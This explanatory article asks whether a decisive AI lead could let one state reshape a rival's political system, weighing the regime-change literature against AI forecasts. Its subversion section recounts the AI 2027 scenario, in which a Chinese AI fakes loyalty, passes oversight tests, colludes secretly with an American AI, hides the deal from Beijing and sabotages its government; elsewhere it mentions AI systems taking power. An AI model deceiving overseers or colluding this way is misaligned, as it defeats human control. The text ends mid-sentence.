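# Could a decisive AI advantage let one state reshape a rival's political system?

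## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Foreign-imposed regime change occurs when one state removes another's leader or government by force, threat or covert action. Political scientists count more than a hundred cases since 1816. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a state with a large enough lead in AI could go further, by defeating, outgrowing or subverting a rival great power and then choosing the rival's political system. A political system here means the rules and institutions that decide who governs and how, not the people in office.

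The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. Writers usually have in mind a lead in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose holders think the first state to build superintelligence could easily disarm its rivals and keep its supremacy afterwards. Many scholars of past regime changes argue that states that defeat a government have seldom controlled the one that replaces it. Others doubt that any AI lead will grow large enough, or last long enough, to let one state defeat its rivals this way.

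Recent events have made the question topical. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Fortune (2026) reported that barely an hour after the first missiles struck, President Donald Trump told Iranians that this was the moment to seize control of their destiny. Weeks earlier, US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Competition in AI has sharpened over the same months. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of China's best, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible if Washington closed the gaps in its controls on chip exports. Anthropic sells some of those models and campaigns for those controls, so it has a stake in the argument. Even so, it warned against assuming that one side could reach a point where it had won for good.

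A lead of several months is far from dominance over every rival, and a state with a longer lead would still have to turn it into geopolitical power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supposes that one of the two powers has already built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. It concludes that geopolitical dominance would not follow automatically. The state would have to apply the technology to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and in some cases this could prove unworkable.

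### From a lead to lasting control

The full claim is a chain of four steps:

1. A state gains a decisive lead in AI.
2. The lead lets it defeat, coerce or subvert its rival.
3. The winner installs a new government or a new political system.
4. That system stays as the winner wants it.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. If each of the four steps had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would have about a 24 per cent chance.

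Researchers disagree about whether any state will gain a decisive lead. RAND, an American research organisation, describes two ways an early advantage in AGI could develop. In the first, rivals invest and imitate, as they did with earlier technologies, and the advantage wears away, though how fast is uncertain. In the second, the leader uses its head start to hold its rivals back permanently. The record so far fits the first better. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* points out that Chinese laboratories have tended to trail American ones by only months. But people did most of the research during that period, and believers in a decisive lead expect the gap to widen once AI systems take over the research. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an AI that went from human level to far beyond it within weeks would leave every competitor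 behind, whereas improvement over months or years would probably leave several projects advancing together.

Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* usefully separates the claim that some achievable AI would give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment. Advocates of racing ahead usually assume both without arguing for them.

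A state with such a lead might be unable to use it, because a rival with nuclear weapons can retaliate, or it might be unwilling to. Pimpale recalls the early Cold War, when for some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several senior officers favoured a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but President Dwight Eisenhower recoiled from the expected number of dead. Bostrom separates having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale thinks a weapon that its owner would never use hardly counts, and so calls an advantage decisive only if the holder could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. By that definition, a state could use a decisive strategic advantage to the full and leave its rival's political system unchanged.

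The later steps have failed in different ways. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that great superiority is not enough to subjugate a weaker country, and calls all three abject failures. In Vietnam the United States never defeated the government in Hanoi. In Afghanistan it drove out the Taliban in 2001 and helped to install a new system, which collapsed when the Taliban returned in 2021. In Iraq it toppled Saddam Hussein's government within weeks, and that government never came back, but the violence that followed was not part of Washington's plan. The United States failed to win only in Vietnam. In Afghanistan and Iraq it won but then failed to get or keep the result it wanted, and a better weapon might not have changed that.

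A swift military victory is no evidence that the victor will control what comes next, nor does a poor record of building governments after wars suggest that an AI lead could not disarm a nuclear power.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Regime change" in ordinary speech covers at least four results, and a state can achieve one without the others.

Removing a leader is the narrowest way to reshape a rival's political system. In the opening days of the 2026 war, the attack on Iran killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By mid-March, according to Vatanka's *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime* (2026), the regime had quickly replaced him with his son Mojtaba, and the Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects the Islamic system, had gained more power. Chatham House judged in *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) that by July the state still had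 the cohesion and security forces it needed to survive.

Forcing a government to obey on particular policies changes what it does but leaves it in place. The usual method is compellence, which uses threats to make another state do something, unlike deterrence, which stops it from acting. After Maduro's capture in Venezuela, for example, Trump reached a tacit accommodation with Maduro's political movement, which gave access to oil and kept power, according to IEP Bocconi's *Decapitation Without Collapse*. In *Venezuela Needs Regime Change* (2026), the political scientist Javier Corrales argued that Washington had removed the dictator but kept the dictatorship.

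Changing institutions means rebuilding the system beneath the top leader, including the constitution, the courts and the way people win office. Afghanistan's 2004 constitution did this on paper and, for some years, in practice.

Durable control is influence over who governs a country, and how, that lasts for decades, including after foreign troops leave. Japan still lives under the constitution it adopted in 1947, during the American occupation. The kind of political system that lasted suited the United States, but this is control only in a qualified sense, because Japanese voters choose the government.

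Statements of the AI claim differ in which of these outcomes they describe. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage from *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which a victorious America guarantees not to interfere in China's affairs if China accepts limits on the spread of superintelligence. This outcome is obedience on one policy. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, superintelligent systems help bring about a coup in China followed by democratic elections, which is institutional change. Much weaker evidence would support a claim about obedience on one policy than a claim about institutional change.

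### How researchers define and measure regime change

Most of the statistical work uses a definition from the political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten. According to Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, a case counts when one state's government removes another state's effective leader by force or coercion and the target remains formally sovereign. The definition excludes annexation but includes threats that drive a ruler from office and covert operations such as the one in Iran in 1953. Downes and Monten found 107 cases, from Austria's removal of a revolutionary government in the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies in 1821 to the overthrow of Saddam in 2003. Downes later assembled 120 cases for the years 1816 to 2008.

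Ray, a political scientist who reviewed that later work, describes its three categories. A leadership change replaces only the leader or leaders. An institutional change also builds new institutions. In a restoration, the intervener brings back an earlier regime.

Regime change does not require occupation, which is the temporary rule of a territory by a foreign army that does not claim it as its own. Many interveners have tried to avoid occupation because it is expensive. Edelstein (2011), in *Occupational Hazards*, counts 26 occupations since 1815. The legal definition still in force dates from the Hague Regulations of 1907 and, as Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Occupied Territory* explains, depends on whether a hostile authority has effective control of the territory.

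Researchers mostly judge the results by four measures:

- **Civil war onset.** Does a civil war begin in the target country, usually within ten years? Researchers compare the yearly risk with that of countries that had no imposed change.
- **Violent removal of leaders.** How long does an imposed leader last before a coup, revolt or assassination, compared with leaders who came to power in other ways? Losing an election or reaching the end of a term counts separately, as regular removal.
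- **Disputes with the intervener.** Do the two states threaten or use force against each other in the following decade?
- **Democracy scores.** Indexes grade countries each year on features such as competitive elections and limits on the executive. The Polity index, for instance, runs from −10 to +10.

Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, used the first three measures and found that regime change tends to make civil war and violent removal more likely without making conflict between the two states less likely.

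None of the four directly measures durable control. A country that stayed peaceful under a long-serving ruler who ignored the foreign patron would do well on two of them. Democracy scores measure success only for an intervener that wants democracy. They are little help in judging whether an autocracy that won an AI race could export its own system.

### What the historical record cannot settle

The hardest problem in this research is the selection effect, which arises because countries targeted for intervention already differed from those that were not. States rarely overthrow the governments of stable, contented countries, so if civil war follows, the country may have been heading for one anyway. Researchers deal with this partly by matching, comparing each target with a country that had similar relevant traits but no intervention.

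Comparing only similar countries, a method called matching, can change a study's result. According to Peceny, Downes and Monten tested whether active efforts to build democratic institutions lead to democracy. Such efforts had a clear positive association with democracy in a simple comparison and in a statistical model using all 6,618 cases in their data. When they matched targets with similar countries, the association was significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that strong up to one time in ten. Peceny agrees that the matched result deserves more weight, but it does not settle whether such efforts lead to democracy.

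The result also depends on which cases are counted. Peceny notes that the definition excludes civil war settlements brokered by outside powers, such as the Dayton Accords in Bosnia, and American pressure on allied autocrats to liberalise, as in El Salvador in the 1980s. Several of those countries became more democratic, so leaving them out makes intervention look worse. The definition also excludes attempts that never toppled anyone, such as American support for the UNITA rebels in Angola, which makes intervention look better. Peceny suspects that the two omissions roughly cancel out, but nobody has shown this.

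Ray's more technical objection is that some of the background factors Downes adjusts for may be consequences of regime change. As a hypothetical example, if an invasion wrecks a country's economy and the wrecked economy leads to civil war, adjusting for the state of the economy hides part of the damage the invasion did.

No state has yet held a decisive AI lead, so past cases can test only whether a state can install a new political system in another country and whether that system lasts. They provide no direct evidence of how such a lead would arise or whether it would overcome a nuclear-armed opponent. Mateusz observes that the ability to impose one's values on other countries without unacceptable moral harm would be unprecedented. This is a reason to doubt the claim, but it also gives the claim's defenders a reason to set the past cases aside.

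Most past targets were also far weaker than a great power. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes studied seventy cases from the twentieth century and found that democracy took hold after an intervention mainly where the country was already rich, socially homogeneous and experienced in representative government. They expected future targets to be poor and diverse. A great-power rival might be neither, and in that respect the past record could be too pessimistic. But it would also be much larger than the usual target, with a stronger state and a bigger army. Germany and Japan in 1945 are the nearest parallels, and neither had nuclear weapons.

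The 2026 interventions in Iran and Venezuela do not fill the gap. In both, a superpower acted against a much weaker state, and neither led to an occupation. They are also too recent for the standard measures, because a ten-year count of civil wars, coups and disputes will not be complete until 2036.

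## The case that an AI lead would let one state remake another

People who expect an AI lead to let one state remake a rival's political system argue from analogies, economic models and scenarios. They describe four routes: defeating the rival's armed forces, outgrowing its economy, turning its own AI systems against it, and using AI for the policing and persuading that rulers have always needed people to do. Most of these writers explain how one state could come to dominate but not how it would then establish a lasting new government in the rival. Some of them fear what could follow that dominance.

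### Military dominance

Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, is an early and blunt statement of the military argument. With superintelligence, he reasons, a state could run billions of AI researchers and engineers to design weapons. He expects this to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a two- or three-year lead in superintelligence would be worth more than a 20-year lead in ordinary weapons development.

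Aschenbrenner's model for such a gap is the Gulf War of 1991, when he estimates the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, all modest compared with what he expects from superintelligence.

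The 1991 victory did not change who ruled Iraq. The coalition fought to expel Iraqi forces from Kuwait, not to remove Saddam, and he stayed in power until the invasion of 2003. The casualty figures therefore show how thoroughly a technological lead can beat an army, but not whether the coalition could have chosen Iraq's next government, since it did not try to.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence would overcome those too, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call such capabilities speculative and think it far from clear that anyone could reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a bearable level.

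Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of only months might be enough. The first superintelligent systems could shut down an older military by hacking, or direct drones that threaten every opposing leader and official with instant death. Such a threat would be an extreme form of compellence, and it is the closest he comes to explaining how the winner could force a government to change rather than just defeat its army.

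He wants democracies to hold military primacy because he fears what a dictator would do with superintelligence, abroad and at home, where an obedient robot police force could end the risk of coups and popular revolts. He does not argue for exporting the American system. He writes that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and he hopes the winners will let "radically different values flourish". He proposes using the lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, and cites as precedent the nuclear bargain in which the United States offered help with peaceful uses of the technology in exchange for rules against the spread of weapons. He also admits that anyone who holds such power will find it hard not to use it.

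### Outgrowing a rival

A state might reach dominance without threatening anybody. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could grow until every other economy was negligible by comparison.

Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects AGI to change this. A country could then spend its output on making more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, and the added labour would produce more output. In his simplest version each economy follows

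Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback. Under this equation the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so the bigger country grows faster. Suppose one economy starts at twice the size of another. By the time the bigger one has doubled, it is three times the size of the smaller, and by the time it has grown tenfold it is eleven times the size. Taken literally, the equation makes output infinite at a finite date, so it can describe only a stretch of growth before physical limits bite.

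The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to pull ahead alone, the countries producing the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it, so a leader needs more than half. Davidson finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The estimate works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, now about one to three, rather than to the American share, which would then exceed 100 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

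No country is self-sufficient, especially in advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third, and thinks a government might accept this if output were going to double at least once a year. He thinks it would more likely withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to bargain for terms that kept it ahead.

Davidson's main reason for doubt is that followers can copy the leader's technology. They can take apart a robot or a chip, train their models on the answers of a leading one, or steal secrets, and copying a technology is cheaper than discovering it. AGI might speed this up. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies selling AI would earn most by telling, say, German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built,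 would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block its own companies' most profitable sales. Davidson can imagine that happening after a coup by a small group, or if a bloc of allies extended today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A country that managed it could make its lead permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He calls all these conclusions tentative and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. His analysis also leaves out the possibility that other states would intervene by force.

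*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND paper by Tobias Sytsma (2026), models two blocs and measures the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their computing hardware. Most gaps shrink as the follower catches up by copying, but three feedbacks can widen them. Better AI may speed up AI research, wide use may generate experience that improves the technology, and income from AI may pay for more hardware.

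Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. In 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the head start and how fast capital moved, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the blocs returned to parity. In the rest they drifted apart slowly, and the leader was on average 30 per cent richer at the end.

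These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for how fast the gap in AI quality widens or narrows by itself. In 96 per cent of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, the quality gap widened by itself, as it would if better AI sped up AI research. Sytsma drew the rate evenly from −0.30 to 0.5 a year, so about five runs in eight started with a gap that widened this way. The upper limit of 0.5 assumes, among other things, that a quarter of the leader's gain in research speed would survive imitation, which nobody has measured. Someone who expects faster copying would choose a lower limit and see dominance less often. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human workers, works reliably and stays under control. Sytsma presents the results as what could happen under these conditions and warns against reading them as forecasts.

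The economic route is slower than Aschenbrenner's. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about ten years to reach the hundredfold gap if AI improves itself, though the fastest runs take about three. If the lead grows only through use and investment, the median is about 14.5 years. The follower would have time to react, but reacting might not help. Sytsma tested a package of measures to deprive the leader of chips and slow its research, beginning once the leader was five times richer. At full strength, the package averted the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with it.

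Neither Sytsma nor Davidson claims that wealth would decide how another country is governed. Sytsma says that such an economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce, which would depend on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices that the model leaves out. Davidson mentions other countries' sovereignty only to suggest that the leader might promise to respect it so that those countries would not resist while the leader claimed the solar system.

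### Subversion from within

*AI 2027* describes a change of government in a great power in some detail. The scenario centers on two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, and the AI systems they build. It has two endings. In the one called the slowdown, the United States pauses to make its AI trustworthy and then resumes the race.

In February 2028 the President asks OpenBrain's latest system, Safer-3, for advice. It sets out three options. The United States could hold its AI back and let China overtake it. It could race until it was able to crush China militarily or destroy it from inside without firing a shot. Or it could make a deal. The President chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". Both countries start building robot factories and armies, and hand more and more decisions to their AI systems.

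By June the American side suspects that the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to serve its makers. American diplomats offer a set of tests. The Chinese have older AI models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. In July it secretly approaches its American counterpart, Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China, and proposes a deal. Safer-4 would get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. Safer-4 could do more or less as it likes on Earth, and DeepCent-2 would let it turn China into a puppet state in exchange for an extra few per cent.

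Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 design a third AI, Consensus-1, to hold them both to the agreement, along with chips that can run only Consensus-1. They use a peace treaty as cover. Safer-4 tells the White House the whole plan, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Both countries then begin replacing their chips.

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the Communist Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress them. The scenario then describes a bloodless, "drone-assisted coup followed by democratic elections". Similar events take place elsewhere, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

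In early 2028 of the AI 2027 scenario, the American system multiplies the speed of AI research by 200 and the Chinese system by 150. This modest lead improves the American share in the secret bargain, but the party falls because it has entrusted its security to a system that works against it. The outcome also depends on the American system being loyal, and AI 2027 says that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about the technical problem of making it so. In the other ending, AI systems themselves take over. A government that kept AI out of its army and police would be harder to betray in this way, although in the scenario it would also fall behind.

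AI 2027 presents its scenario as a forecast and does not endorse many of the actions in it. In 2028, a small Oversight Committee that includes the President and several allies commands the AI systems. It must eventually hand that power to democratic institutions or use it against them, and the paper treats both outcomes as plausible. In the second case, China's new voters could end up living under an order run by a handful of Americans.

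### Automated repression

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries more about what a government could do to its own people, and about a state that extended the same methods to everyone else. He imagines powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. If one state's military controlled this and other states had nothing comparable, he thinks the others would have as little chance as mice in a war with humans.

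He lists four tools. The first is fully autonomous weapons, swarms of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. The second is AI surveillance, which could read the world's electronic messages, list everyone who disagrees with the government and find disloyal groups before they grow. The third is propaganda, in which a personal AI agent would get to know someone over years and use what it learns to shape their opinions. The fourth is strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck" that would tell a ruler how to combine the other three.

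Amodei thinks one state might be able to take over another without invading, using only two of these tools, surveillance and propaganda. The victim's government might never have a clear moment when it saw what was happening and could justify a nuclear response. He considers this possibility too dangerous to ignore but does not estimate how likely it is. The essay does not settle the empirical question of how far AI can change people's political loyalties.

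Amodei fears these tools whoever holds them. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He would completely rule out democracies using mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens, and he wants an international taboo under which the worst uses would count as crimes against humanity.

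He recommends denying chips to autocracies, arming democracies with AI, and using intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A coalition of democracies with the best AI could then contain autocracies and limit how they use the technology on their own people. This goes further than deterrence because it targets what governments do within their borders, but it falls well short of choosing a new government for China. At one point he raises a stronger view, that autocracy may be a form of government people cannot accept once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable with industry, but he does not say that anyone should enforce this view.

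### Ruling without people's cooperation

The coup in *AI 2027* and the repression that Amodei fears both assume that AI could replace the people a ruler depends on, a premise that *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) states most directly. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, which spreads power through society. A workforce of AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check. Strikes and civil disobedience could fail because the ruler would replace the strikers, and the ruler could dispense even with the allies who had staged the coup.

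Amodei argues that autocrats need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. Anthropic repeated the point in May 2026, saying that powerful AI might end China's dependence on human enforcers. Aschenbrenner applies the same idea to robot police, and *AI 2027* imagines a dictator with a wholly loyal AI security service.

Relying on machines to put down protests makes the Chinese government in *AI 2027* easier to overthrow, because the crackdown fails when the machines stop obeying. In Amodei's account, it makes a government harder to overthrow, because machines do not refuse to fire on a crowd. A foreign power that could make a rival's machines disobey and deploy obedient ones of its own would have a way to remove the rival's government and protect whatever replaced it.

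That combination would set an AI-equipped victor apart from earlier ones. Foreign rulers have relied on the cooperation of local officials, police and elites. If AI systems could do the work of clerks, interpreters, informers and constables, a victor could in principle govern a hostile country without local partners. These arguments mostly concern rulers at home and do not work out the foreign case in any detail, so this extension is an inference from their premise. It is also unclear whether machines could replace local partners entirely, since a local official also brings knowledge, contacts and some standing with the public.

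The premise depends on AI that is both capable and obedient. Much of a state's work is physical, and Davidson and his co-authors have in mind AI that can direct robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. They wrote in April 2025 that all of this required AI far beyond what then existed. If developers failed to give the AI the intended goals, a coup might succeed for a time and then the AI might take power for itself. Developers also choose whether AI obeys one person. They could instead train military AI to follow the law, have many people monitor it and test it for hidden loyalties, as both *AI 2027* and Davidson and colleagues recommend. These safeguards are meant to protect a country from its own leaders, though, and a foreign victor would have little reason to install them for the people it had defeated.

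Where the conditions hold, AI could also make the new political order last. Rulers die, successors change course and officials lose faith, but AI systems could go on pursuing the same goals indefinitely. Davidson and his co-authors think that people who seized power in the leading AI country might gain control over the rest of the world and keep it in this way. If they ruled only one state, other states might be able to stop them from making their rule permanent.

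### What the authors would do with a lead

Writing since Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay adds more about how dominance could arise than about what it would be used for. In 2025 Davidson thought it unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world, the strangest form of the economic route. The company's factories and robots would have to double about once a month, and he expected them to double closer to once a year just after AGI. He later added a note saying that the better comparison was with AI that had already improved itself rapidly, which made the idea more plausible to him.

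Amodei's position changed little during 2026. In May his company, Anthropic, wrote that it hoped a large American lead would, by 2028, deter aggression and bring leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It did not propose regime change. In January Amodei had compared the advantage to that of humans over mice, and in June he compared it to that of Marines over medieval swordsmen. The Decoder's news report *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his call in the June essay for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and shut adversaries out of them.

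Rivals may not find such limited aims reassuring. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for a state's use of a decisive lead to threaten another country's survival, and ask how the United States could convince others that it would never do this. They see two obstacles. First, a country that would suffer for breaking a promise today may suffer very little for breaking it once it is far more powerful than everyone else. Second, intentions change, because new people take office and because people may begin to want something once they find they can do it. A government that sincerely planned only to contain its rivals might reconsider once replacing them looked easy. Adversaries who expect that might attack before the lead becomes decisive, even if it would never have become so.

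## The case that defeating a government does not give control of the next one

Political scientists who study foreign-imposed regime change find that states that remove foreign governments have usually done so quickly and then failed to get what they wanted from the successor. Downes makes the fullest case for this view in *Catastrophic Success*. Most scenarios of a decisive AI lead instead treat overcoming the rival as the hard part and assume that a suitable new government will follow more or less by itself.

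### Strong interveners, weak targets

Downes's 120 cases involve 153 interveners because some states acted together. World Beyond War's *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure* repeats his tally, in which the United States took part in 33 cases, Britain and the Soviet Union in 16 each, Prussia or Germany in 14, France in 11 and Guatemala in eight. World Beyond War, which campaigns against all wars, considers the list far too selective. Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous*, citing Downes's research, places about 20 of the American cases in Latin America or the Caribbean. In 1954 alone, Washington ousted three Guatemalan leaders in succession.

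The typical case, then, pits a strong state against a much weaker one, and the most common result is a leadership change. Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash*, a review of the book, explains that Downes thinks the gains rarely justify the risks, because countries that are easy to topple pose little threat. This argument is much weaker when the target is a great power, since removing a dangerous rival's government could be worth a great deal. The rest of his case rests on two mechanisms that take effect only after the victory, and it does not depend on how much the intervener stands to gain.

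### How a defeated army becomes an insurgency

An invader can beat an army without capturing it. In what Downes calls military disintegration, a quick defeat breaks the army apart and its soldiers scatter into the countryside, many of them armed. They have lost their pay and standing, and some would rather fight than accept a lower place under the new rulers. They then form the core of an insurgency.

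*The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* (Reiter 2011) helps to explain why the new government cannot stop the rebels. Fighting has often wrecked the capital, the roads and the power supply. Experienced officials may be in prison or banned from office because they served the old regime. The government cannot provide clean water or police the country, and the presence of foreign troops gives people a reason to support the rebels.

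Cambodia went through most of these steps. *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (Farrell, 2011) quotes an essay by Downes on the case. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and quickly defeated the Khmer Rouge in conventional battles, but Pol Pot, other leaders and many fighters escaped to the jungle along the Thai and Laotian borders. From there they fought Vietnam's chosen ruler, Heng Samrin, and the occupying army for a decade.

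Iraq is the disputed case. Paul Bremer, the American administrator, dissolved the Iraqi army by decree in May 2003, and Reiter notes that many people consider this the greatest American mistake of the war. Downes replies that the army had already fallen apart and the decree only made matters worse. If the decree was to blame, a wiser occupier could have avoided the insurgency, but if the army dissolved because it lost so fast, any invader who wins that quickly risks an insurgency too. The order of events supports Downes on where the scattered soldiers came from, but it doesn't settle whether an early offer of pay and jobs would have brought them back.

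Other civil wars start as part of the new rulers' effort to destroy what is left of the old regime. In Hungary in 1919, a Romanian invasion overthrew the communist government of Béla Kun. His successor, Miklós Horthy, carried out a "White Terror" that killed about 5,000 people accused of communism or communist sympathies.

### The imposed leader's two masters

A leader installed by a foreign power answers to both that power and the domestic public, who want different things. Downes calls this the problem of competing principals, using the economic term for people who delegate tasks to an agent. The foreign patron expects friendly policies, but these are often unpopular, and the leader needs support at home to survive. A leader who carries them out anyway invites a coup or a revolt, while one who drops them angers the patron, who may withdraw protection or invade again.

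Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, use Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to illustrate the problem. In 1997 Rwanda and its allies easily defeated the country's long-time ruler, Mobutu Sese Seko, and replaced him with Laurent-Désiré Kabila, a rebel Rwanda had chosen. Rwanda wanted a government that would act against the Hutu militias sheltering in eastern Zaire, some of whose members had taken part in the 1994 genocide. But many Congolese resented Rwandan officers' influence over Kabila, and in July 1998 he told foreign troops to leave. Within days Rwanda was backing a rebellion against him, 15 months after putting him in power. The war that followed drew in several other African states.

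A new leader may also share the old one's aims, because some policies come from a country's situation and public opinion. *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2018), an article for the political science site Good Authority, cites a poll in which 81 per cent of Iranians called it "very important" for Iran to develop its nuclear programme and 68 per cent wanted a larger regional role for the country. It concludes that even a democratic Iran might keep many of the policies to which Washington objected. Polls in an autocracy may not show how people would vote in a free election, but the same reasoning applies wherever a public and its government agree about a foreign threat.

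Lake, in *The Statebuilder's Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining the intervener's motives. Building a state in a distant country costs so much that only a state with strong interests there will pay for it. Such a state wants a government that serves those interests, so it promotes a loyal leader, whose loyalty to foreigners undermines the government's legitimacy at home. Lake makes an exception for the rare cases in which the intervener and the population already want similar policies, such as West Germany and Japan after 1945.

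Lake wrote *Why Statebuilding Didn't Work in Afghanistan* (2021) as the Taliban returned to power. American officials had complained that Hamid Karzai, the first president after the 2001 invasion, was corrupt and ineffective. Lake thinks Karzai was diverting Western aid to build support in a fractured country, as a leader seeking legitimacy there had to do. His successor, Ashraf Ghani, was a former World Bank official who had spent most of his career abroad and suited Washington better. When American support ended in 2021, soldiers took off their uniforms and went home, and Ghani fled. The Afghan army had also lost the American aircraft and maintenance crews it relied on, so a lack of legitimacy is not the only possible explanation for how quickly it collapsed.

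If Lake is right, an intervener must either accept a government that adopts policies it dislikes or support a loyal one forever.

### Civil wars, coups and renewed conflict

About a third of the regime changes Downes counted were followed by civil war within ten years, or about 4 per cent a year if the risk were spread evenly. His 2011 essay put the share at more than 40 per cent. By either figure, most targets had no civil war in that period. We can't tell from either figure how much regime change raises the risk unless we know how often similar countries have civil wars anyway.

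Reiter reports that a study he wrote with Goran Peic on civil wars since 1920 found that regime change after a war between states made civil war eight times more likely. The figure covers only governments that fell in such wars. Those countries had also suffered defeat and destruction, so it does not measure the effect of overthrows in general.

Downes compared imposed leaders with others who held office between 1875 and 2004 and found that the imposed leaders were more likely to be removed violently. According to Ray's summary of the results, replacing only the leader is particularly likely to end badly, above all when the army disintegrates or the patron and the public have conflicting priorities. Leaders installed without new institutions have little to rely on except the patron.

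The strong form of the AI claim concerns institutional change. The most common kind of regime change, which replaces leaders but leaves institutions in place, also has the worst results, so Downes's overall averages may understate what a determined victor could do. But interveners choose where to attempt institutional change, and they may choose the more promising countries.

Downes and O'Rourke tested whether an intervener and its target get on better after a regime change. They collected all successful open regime changes of the past 200 years and the covert attempts, successful or not, that the United States made during the Cold War. They compared each intervener and its target with pairs of states in which no regime change had happened. Over the next ten years, the intervener and its target were as likely to clash as the other pairs, even when the intervener had tried to promote democracy.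 Clashes became more likely when it had installed a dictator. Zachary and Downes found that economic gains have been no more dependable, and that the United States was not unusual in getting no windfall after the fall of Saddam.

### When occupations succeed

An intervener that wants to rebuild institutions usually has to stay. In a 2004 article, Edelstein examined when occupations succeed, using 24 cases since 1815. He excluded colonies, annexations and wartime conquests, and judged each case by whether it secured the occupier's long-term interests at a reasonable cost. By that standard, seven succeeded (29 per cent), four had mixed results and 13 failed. Six of the seven successes began in the last years of the Second World War or at its end: Italy, western Austria, West Germany, Japan, Japan's Ryukyu Islands and North Korea. The seventh was the allied occupation of France from 1815 to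 1818.

Edelstein explains the pattern by a tension. An occupation needs years to work, but the longer it lasts, the more the population resents it and the more the occupier's own public wants to leave. Three conditions buy time. The population may need help to rebuild after a destructive war. It may share with the occupier a fear of some outside power. Or it may believe the occupier's promise to leave and hand over to an independent government. His results were these:

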